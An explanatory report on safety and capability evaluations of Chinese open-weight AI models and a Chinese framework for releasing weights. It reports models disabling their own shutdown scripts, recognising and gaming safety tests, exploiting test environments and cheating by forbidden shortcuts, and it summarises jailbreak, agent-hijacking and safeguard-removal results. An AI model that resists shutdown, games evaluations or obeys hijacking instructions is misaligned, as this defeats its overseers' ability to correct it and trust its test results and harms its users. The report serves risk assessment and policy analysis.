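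Concordia concluded that open and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed and open models scored notably lower in biology. This finding gives only limited support to Chinese companies that publish their weights, because people can retrain open models, and similar safety scores then do not mean similar risk. The fall in the indices for DeepSeek and Qwen would be much more reassuring if it came from the models knowing less about dangerous subjects than if it came from better refusals, which retraining can remove.

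The same doubt applies to Concordia AI's finding, in its first-quarter report of May 2026, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In open models, better safeguards against misuse help mainly against people who use the model as published. Poor safety against loss of control can harm users who don't intend any misuse, such as a company that downloads an agent and gives it access to its servers.

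By August, Concordia was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so a change in the tests may explain part of the increase. The leading models also became much better during 2026, so a real increase would be unsurprising.

### With and without guardrails

DeepSeek was one of the first to test an open Chinese model both alone and with a risk control system, in this case the one from its own service. It published the results in its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. The evaluation used public safety benchmarks and DeepSeek's own questions, and included prompts in many languages and attempts to get round refusals. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found it much better with the control system. It also warned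 that people could fine-tune a public model and weaken its built-in protections.

The evaluation's design was sensible for a company that both hosts its model and gives the weights away. But most of the questions concerned general harms such as discrimination and crime, so the evaluation gave only limited evidence about frontier risk. The weights had also been public for eight months by then.

DeepSeek later paid Concordia to test a newer model specifically for frontier risks. 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*, notes that most companies that had commissioned such outside audits were American. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 25 November, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's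 GPT 5.6 Sol.

The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot experiments or interpret DNA sequences. It was worse than its predecessor at manipulating people covertly, because its attempts were easier to spot.

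The figures for resisting shutdown, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, come from the loss-of-control tests. Concordia found that the model had little ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. A model that resists shutdown but can do little else to escape control is more a warning sign than an immediate danger.

Guardrails also made the model much harder to misuse. When Concordia's evaluators attacked it with prompts they adapted during the test, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The largest gain was smaller than the largest loss, so the guardrails probably did not make up for the attacks in every area. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

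The 40% figure warrants caution. Concordia often found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. This might lead a model to behave better than usual or to treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle. The model also tended to look up answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia checked the logs for this behaviour and for refusals that could make a capable model look weak.

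Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found that how often a DeepSeek model disabled its shutdown script depended heavily on its instructions. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model, a later release, had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. According to Blanco's *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (2026), on the blog of the web host Donweb, the model, V4.1-Flash-1017, disabled the script in 39% of tests when the evaluators only warned it that it would be stopped. The rate fell to between 2% and 2.56% when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

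The two groups tested different models, so the similarity between 39% and 40% may be a coincidence. But Fangcun's result suggests that shutdown resistance depends partly on how a model interprets its task, and that a well-meaning downloader could reduce it by adding a sentence to the instructions. This would not stop a user who wanted the model to resist shutdown. The result also means that a single percentage for "shutdown resistance" is hard to interpret without the exact wording of the instructions.

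DeepSeek's payment did not necessarily affect the results. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, for a fee agreed in advance. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the published ones are not very flattering. Concordia also had a connection to Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was in the comparison, because the two wrote the open-weight framework together.

### Testing a copy that someone has changed

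Concordia tested DeepSeek's model through an unguarded API, sending requests and reading the replies without using the weights. This approximates testing a downloaded, unaltered copy fairly well, and Concordia could use similar methods on GPT 5.6 Sol, whose weights are not public. However, the evaluators could not measure what DeepSeek's model would do after an attacker had fine-tuned it, even though its weights were available for such a test.

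Concordia evidently understands the difference, because its framework with Z.ai, published the same month, calls for tests of altered models. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, co-wrote both documents. The test did not follow the framework's advice, perhaps because retraining a very large model is expensive or because the company commissioned the test before the framework was finished.

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than its leading competitors, but further training on biology or hacking might narrow that gap and change the findings considerably. Evaluators would have to retrain the Chinese models to find out, because they differ in size and training from gpt-oss, the model that OpenAI retrained.

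Concordia also published its assessment late. If the number in the model's name is its release date, 13 August, the weights had already been available for more than three months. The findings could still persuade a company that uses the model to install guardrails.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, propose a permanent public centre to assess the risks of open-source AI. It would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and would judge models by both capability and spread. The scholars say China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and to track how far the models spread. According to *AI Safety in China*, they think open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that this could change quickly if the models' abilities jump.

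TC260, the national standards committee, could also require tests suited to open weights. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Wei Kai of CAICT among the vice-chairs. Two of the main testing bodies therefore have a say in future standards. The priorities TC260 announced in April include agents and guardrails, but there is no separate item on testing downloaded or modified models.

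## Tests of Chinese models by foreign governments and independent groups

Evaluators outside China mostly put the strongest Chinese open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones, depending on what they measure. They have also found that the models' refusals do little to stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Nobody has yet measured how much harm a particular release adds, though American politicians have used these findings as if they were such a measurement.

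Most of the published tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI usually downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, so it tests the same unmodified models that anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested some of the same models.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

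CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model tested, V3.1.

The most quoted numbers come from two security tests. The first tested jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The second tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent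 phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' passwords.

The hijacking result matters mainly to companies that adopt the model, because attackers might turn the companies' own agents against them. The jailbreak result concerns malicious users, but it matters less for open-weight models than it seems, because those users could also fine-tune a model that resisted 92% of jailbreaks to stop refusing.

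CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This has little to do with frontier risk, but NIST announced it in the same list of shortcomings as the security findings.

### What the 2026 models could do

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model is given a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

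GLM-5.2 was reportedly almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, also found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. These findings may be compatible with its ExploitBench result, because ExploitBench provides the flaw and tests whether a model can turn it into a working attack. GLM-5.2 could have been excellent at finding flaws but mediocre at exploiting them.

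In July, the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 together a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a small set of cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report that month gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points on this test means little. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

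The institutes also gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. These were the results over repeated attempts:

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

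An attacker may care more about the last column than the average. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one success. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access.

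Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to have been a larger step. Anthropic tested it and found that, like Mythos Preview, it had a strong ability to build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also cites CAISI's conclusion of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

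The security research firm Irregular got a more modest result, with GLM-5.3 completing 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests in which the model broke its instructions. Cheating makes capability scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut has not shown that it can do the task. It is also undesirable in a model that people will run as an agent.

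### Counting the gap in months

Evaluators often express the distance between two models as the time by which one trails the other. CAISI explained its method when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026:

1. Collect the results of many models on the same benchmarks, in this case 35 models and 16 benchmarks.
2. Estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task.
3. Find the American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one.
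4. Count the months between their releases.

The estimates of ability and difficulty come from a formula that educational researchers use for exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's probability of solving it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On the scale that CAISI published, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

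In CAISI's tests, the closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. CAISI included some non-public tests and chose all its tests before seeing the results, whereas a developer can choose which benchmarks to report. The difference does not necessarily mean DeepSeek was dishonest, since any company works hardest on the tests its customers know.

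UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills, measured with 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and the same 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but in the network attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

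V4 Pro fits that range less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. Its lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, close to CAISI's general figure.

Two later estimates differ more widely. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on an index of general benchmarks.

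| Estimate | Models and tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
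| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but much worse on its hacking puzzles, scoring 32% to Opus's 46%. An index with more mathematics would make the gap look shorter.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro counts only to the release of its weights. By 3 December another 29 days had passed, making the gap 93 days, or about three months. The gap is smallest at release and grows until somebody publishes a better open model.

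Evaluators must also decide which closed models to include. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, so a comparison of publicly available models would exclude it. A comparison with the best model known to exist would include it and would usually produce a longer gap.

A gap measured in percentages depends on how hard the test is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. On easy tests, all good models score near the maximum and differ by a point or two. In one CAISI report, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above Mythos Preview, but well under half of Mythos Preview's score for building exploits.

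The size of the gap matters for the argument that China can keep publishing weights while it learns from American accidents. UK AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to fix their systems before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards. For both purposes, the gap in the most dangerous subject is more useful than an average over many subjects.

### What the models refused

A model's refusal rate does not measure its capability, and a model that refuses often can still do harm. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when evaluators used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. Jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set it, so an attacker who presented the job as ordinary security work would not have needed a jailbreak.

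In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models' refusals with their companies' filters on, because the public can only use them that way. It added no filters to the Chinese models, because someone who downloads them gets none. The result fairly describes what users of each model encounter, but it doesn't establish that Z.ai trained its model to refuse less well than its American competitors trained theirs.

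CAISI switched off the American models' filters for the capability tests. Its report therefore compares GLM-5.2 with unusually powerful versions of the American models in those tests and with unusually cautious versions elsewhere. Taken together, the results don't describe an American model that the public can use.

Other testers also met little resistance from Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the evaluators dealt with this by asking again. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards.

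CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound. Like the Chinese evaluators, it did not test a copy with the refusals removed. GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, a great improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 models. This resistance should protect businesses that use GLM-5.2 as an agent, but it does not protect people from criminals who use the model to attack them.

### How much harm a release adds

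Evaluators call what a model adds to people's existing abilities its uplift. NIST was still working out how to measure it in late 2026: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comments on a draft until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's new term for advanced AI.)

How much GLM-5.3 added to criminals' capabilities could depend entirely on the baseline. Compared with the best model in the world, it added nothing, because Mythos Preview was already stronger. But hardly any criminals could use Mythos Preview. Their baseline was an earlier open model, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or a closed model whose maker might catch them. In the Japanese testing, the ability to develop attack code more than doubled. This suggests that GLM-5.3 was a considerable improvement on what anyone could already download, though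 Kimi K3 had already provided part of the increase.

Low prices could increase harm even if models become no more capable. UK AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was by far the weakest of the three, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Defenders can benefit too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge for GLM-5.3, and no test of a model can establish whether attackers or defenders gain more.

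Attacks are better evidence of harm than benchmarks. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, a Chinese model has already contributed to serious crime. Investigators would need to establish whether the attacker could have done the same with another model or older tools before they could say how much the model helped.

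### Where Chinese and foreign testers agree

Chinese and foreign evaluators broadly agree about the cyber capabilities of DeepSeek's models. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro could not complete a live attack by itself. UK AISI found that the April version did fairly well on short tasks but stalled early in a long attack. The agreement is more convincing because the two groups used different tests and had different reasons for running them.

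CAISI and CAICT both also found weak safeguards. CAISI's 94% result for R1-0528 is more dramatic than CAICT's results for Chinese coding models, but it covers only one model and one kind of request.

DeepSeek rated R1 about as safe as GPT-4o, even without filters. That is harder to reconcile with CAISI's results, but both could be accurate. CAISI's 94% figure is for a later version of R1, and its comparison models were newer than GPT-4o and presumably harder to jailbreak. DeepSeek's questions were also mostly about general harms, and a model can handle those well but still help with malware.

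A model's score from one evaluator is a poor guide to how it would do in another's tests, even on the same benchmark. In November 2025, Concordia's top score on the CyBench hacking puzzles was 40. A month later, CAISI scored GPT-5 at 73.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 40. Concordia may not have tested GPT-5, or it may have allowed fewer attempts or used simpler agent software.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for all the evaluators. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so at nearly the American rate. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Such recognition casts more doubt on tests of behaviour, such as refusals and shutdown resistance, than on tests of exploits, which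 either work or don't.

### The testers' interests

CAISI is a technical body with a political task. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". The government has since renamed it CAISSI. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating adversaries' systems and working for American dominance of international standards.

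Yet CAISI's results have not always suited that purpose. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open models. The British and Chinese results agree with CAISI's on most matters. CAISI's interests probably affect what it chooses to measure and how officials present the results more than they affect the scores.

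Anthropic has a more direct interest in its results. It competes with Z.ai, sells closed models, and had restricted Mythos Preview because it considered such abilities dangerous. A finding that GLM-5.3 combined similar abilities with weak safeguards therefore supports both its products and its policy. CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.3 makes the capability finding more credible, but the comparison of safeguards depends more on which attacks Anthropic chose.

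The House committees used these findings for political purposes in their report of 20 November 2026. In the foreword, the chairmen write that GLM-5.3 can build exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, that anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, and that hackers in South Korea had used a DeepSeek model. Together, these claims do not measure harm from GLM-5.3, because the first is a capability result from a competitor, the second is about safeguards, and the third involves a different company's model.

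The House Homeland Security Committee also concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 matched a model announced five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, and it falls within the range UK AISI had published in July. But a lag of that length is much more worrying now because the American model that GLM-5.3 matched can build a working exploit, unlike earlier leading models.

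The committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model, and their first group of recommendations is to build one. They seem to object to the models' Chinese origin at least as much as to their openness. Replacing Chinese models in American companies might reduce dependence and hijacking, but criminals could still use GLM-5.3.

It is not clear that foreign testing has made Chinese developers more careful. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 nine months after CAISI's report on DeepSeek, and CAISI notes that the company published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. DeepSeek published Concordia's audit five days after the House report, but an audit of that size must have begun well before the report.

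## How Chinese risk frameworks treat open release

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published what seems to be the first Chinese risk framework with separate rules for releasing a model's weights. A developer that follows it may be allowed to offer a model online but have to keep the weights private. The framework is good evidence that some Chinese safety specialists have adjusted to open release. But it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and companies don't have to follow it.

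### From the 2024 report to the open-weight framework

Concordia AI was working on open release before DeepSeek published R1. In April 2024 it published a Chinese report whose title translates as *Responsible Open Sourcing of Foundation Models*. (Foundation models are general-purpose models that other companies build products on.) In the 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues cite the report for one benefit of openness, which is that companies need less computing power, money and time when they can start from a published model. Concordia apparently never regarded open release as simply a danger.

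The warning system in the later frameworks also predates R1. *Towards AI-45° Law*, published in December 2024, the month before R1, proposed a "yellow line" that would warn developers before a model reached a catastrophic "red line". Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need stricter safety measures. The paper presents this as an addition to the responsible scaling policies of companies such as Anthropic, which tie a company's safety measures to what its models can do. The two lines therefore draw more on American policies for closed models than on Chinese open releases.

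Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used both lines in version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025. The framework covered frontier risk in general, whereas Concordia's 2024 report had focused mainly on open release. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory applied version 1.0 to both open and proprietary models to compare the risks of different ways of developing and deploying them, but it sorted both kinds into the same zones, with the same consequences for each.

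Version 2.0 followed in July 2026 and set red lines for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. According to Tse and colleagues, it still relies heavily on the developer's control of the model.

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the open-weight framework as a companion to version 2.0. They kept its stages and its red and yellow lines, but replaced the procedures that would not work once the weights were published. They also told developers to assess the most dangerous model someone could make from the weights, rather than the model as released. They dropped loss of control from the list of risks that open release makes worse, but kept the red lines for it.

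R1 was probably one of several influences on the framework. It has a small role in the companion, where Tse and colleagues use it to illustrate how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak, and how further training can weaken a model's protections. In the 22 months between R1 and the framework, open models became much better at cyberattack and researchers published most of the experiments the framework cites. Concordia also discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai in 2026.

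### The six stages

The general framework already had six stages in its first version, according to *Publications*, a web page that lists the Shanghai framework and related reports. A developer that uses the open-weight framework works through the same six:

1. In risk identification, it lists the ways in which publishing the weights could cause harm or make existing dangers worse.
2. It sets risk thresholds, in the form of red and yellow lines.
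3. In risk analysis, it tests the model to find out whether it has crossed a yellow line.
4. In risk evaluation, it puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone and decides how to release it, if at all.
5. Risk mitigation covers the measures that reduce the danger, from choosing training data to working with the websites that host the model.
6. Risk governance settles who is responsible for all this, both inside the company and among those who later adapt or host the model.

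The stages overlap in practice. A developer whose model is too risky can add safeguards and evaluate it again. It should also start the analysis before the model exists, by estimating how much more dangerous the finished model would be if someone removed its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this difference grows with model size, so choosing to train a very large model is already a decision about safety.

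Before release, the developer should simulate attacks in which someone retrains the model or edits its weights. It should also give auditors access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks as a way to put an upper bound on what a downloader could do. This slightly overstates what the attacks can show, since a stronger team might do better.

After release, a developer has only indirect evidence of misuse. It can study abuse of similar closed models, examine altered copies on public websites and exchange warnings with other companies. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods won't reveal what people do with private copies. The evidence is mainly useful for decisions about the developer's next model.

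Under the framework, developers should also repeat their tests after any major change to the training data, the training method, the model's design or its ability to use tools, and after a change in how they release it. A company that has hosted a model for three months without incident therefore can't rely on its old test results to justify publishing the weights. A framework for closed models would have no reason to distinguish between hosting and publishing.

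### How developers are to judge the danger

Tse and colleagues want developers to leave a larger safety margin for open-weight models, and to set its size by considering deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience together.

The deployment environment is the setting in which people use a model, including local laws and any oversight. A company that hosts its model can impose the same conditions on every customer, but can't assess the settings in which people run downloaded copies.

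The threat source is whoever or whatever might set off the harm. It can be an accident or a fault in the model as well as a malicious person. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use an open model into four groups:

- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can retrain or edit a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it.
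- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computers comparable to those of the company that made it.

A developer that publishes weights can't choose which of these groups can use them. The groups also make each other more dangerous, since ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered.

Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. The most important are bottlenecks, which an attacker cannot do without. A developer may measure these in a hosted model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but for published weights it has to measure the most a well-resourced actor could get from the model by retraining it.

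Societal resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It includes computer security, public education about misinformation, and rules that require DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests in July 2025 considered only the other three parts. Open release can itself increase resilience because defenders get the weights too, but defenders have to adapt faster than the models improve and attackers obtain them.

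A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three parts exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be acceptable in two years, if software companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but this is harder to apply than it sounds because a published model reaches every society at once. Large banks in Shanghai may be ready for it when small hospitals in poorer countries are not. The framework doesn't specify which places a developer should judge by. A cautious developer would choose the less prepared ones, which might rule out many releases, while one that judged by its home country could publish much more.

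### One cyber ability, released in two ways

Suppose a company has trained a model that can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model is useful to someone with a little hacking experience but can't break into a real network by itself. Concordia AI described DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in roughly these terms. The figures in this example are invented.

The company first offers the model through its website. Customers have to prove their identity, and a filter blocks most suspicious requests. Between the filter and the model's own refusals, an attacker has a 2% chance of getting a working attack from each attempt. The company's monitoring catches the attacker after ten attempts and closes the account. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

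1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

That is a real danger, and a patient attacker could open more accounts. But the company can improve its filter after seeing the first few attempts, and withdraw the model if the problem gets worse. Under the general framework, it could reasonably put this service in the yellow zone and keep it running with those protections.

Now suppose that the company publishes the weights. Somebody retrains the model to stop refusing and to write better attack code, then shares the new version. It succeeds in 30% of attempts. An attacker who downloads it and makes the same ten attempts has a chance of success of

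1 − 0.70^10 ≈ 97%

Once the weights are public, the company also can't stop someone from using the model by closing their account after repeated attempts at misuse. The model's underlying ability is the same whether the company sells access online or releases the weights, but release changes the deployment environment, who can alter the model and how much of its ability they can reach. Society is no better prepared for the release than it was for online access, except where defenders have begun using the model themselves. The company should therefore keep the weights private, or give them only to approved users, while it continues to sell access online.

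Tse and colleagues also ask developers to consider marginal risk, which might answer this. In November 2026, a company whose model was clearly weaker than GLM-5.3 at cyberattacks could have argued that releasing it would add little risk, because anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

### Replacing the developer's controls

Much of the open-weight framework replaces measures that stop working once a model's weights are published. Some of the replacements are applied before release, while others rely on hosting websites and the companies that build on the model.

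| Measure that needs developer control | Proposed substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking users' identities | Downloads for approved users only; checks by hosting websites | An approved user can share the file |
| Filtering requests and answers | Removing dangerous material from the training data; safeguards that resist retraining; a separate filter for downloaders to install | Users can supply missing information or switch off the filter |
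| Monitoring use | Watermarks and fingerprints; searches for altered public copies; shared incident reports | Private use stays hidden |
| Overseeing customers' deployments | Internal safety procedures at companies that adapt, host or use the model | The developer can't enforce them |
| Rolling back a release | Attack simulations before publication; staged release | Nothing recalls a downloaded copy |

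The substitutes differ greatly in strength. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable protections. They are less hopeful about making a finished model unlearn a subject, because researchers have broken leading versions of this method by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. An attacker may not have to find harmful examples for retraining, because they can sometimes get a safety-trained model to write them.

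More ambitious methods are still experimental. A developer might train a model with its dangerous abilities in separate modules and leave those modules out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only in small models. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised computer unlocks it. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier-sized model, and a developer that could refuse to unlock a copy would keep much of the control that open release normally gives up.

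Model-hosting websites have some power because most people get their models from a few of them. But the original licence often disappears when someone alters a model and uploads it again, so the website's operators have to recognise that the new version is derived from the old one. Researchers can sometimes do this by comparing models or by looking for a hidden mark in the weights, though a determined user can defeat both methods.

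It is also unclear who should answer for the harm if someone changes a published model and another person misuses it, and Tse and colleagues leave that question open. They mention a European rule under which a company that changes a model enough becomes its legal provider. The rule may work for a business that sells an adapted model under its own name, but it is of little use against an anonymous account.

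### The three zones

In the evaluation stage, the developer has to reach a decision. The zones have the same colours as in the general framework, but a different meaning for weights:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people alter the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protections by the developer and hosting websites | Restrict access or release in stages |
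| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

Tse and colleagues want developers to include uncensored and maliciously retrained versions of a model when judging whether its remaining risk falls in the green zone. A strong coding model that is harmless only because it refuses to write malware would fail that test. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 green ratings for cyberattack did not account for malicious retraining, so they can't justify publishing a model under the newer framework.

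In the yellow zone, a company can give the model to selected researchers and auditors, limit it to certain uses, or host it while evaluating the weights. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, with vetted security partners testing it before the public got the weights.

The framework does not fully address what happens when a staged release ends in unrestricted publication, which removes every protection that depended on restricted access. A delay can still make the release safer if testers find problems that the developer fixes, or if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Otherwise, the final release is as dangerous as an immediate one would have been. A yellow rating should therefore let a company begin a staged release without committing it to finish. Before the last stage, the company would have to show that the weights now qualify for a green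 rating.

A developer can suspend the release of a red-zone model only before publishing it. If researchers discover a year after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework leaves the response to the wider ecosystem. Websites could remove their copies, and defenders could prepare for attacks.

### Judgement without numbers

A company can follow all six stages and still not know whether it may publish. Tse and colleagues write that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but not how much lower. In the cyber example, they would want the company to notice that publication raised an attacker's chance of success, but they give it no way to tell whether the limit on that chance is 20%, 50% or 90%. Two careful teams could reach opposite decisions, and a team whose employer badly wanted to publish could probably interpret the stages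 in a way that allowed it.

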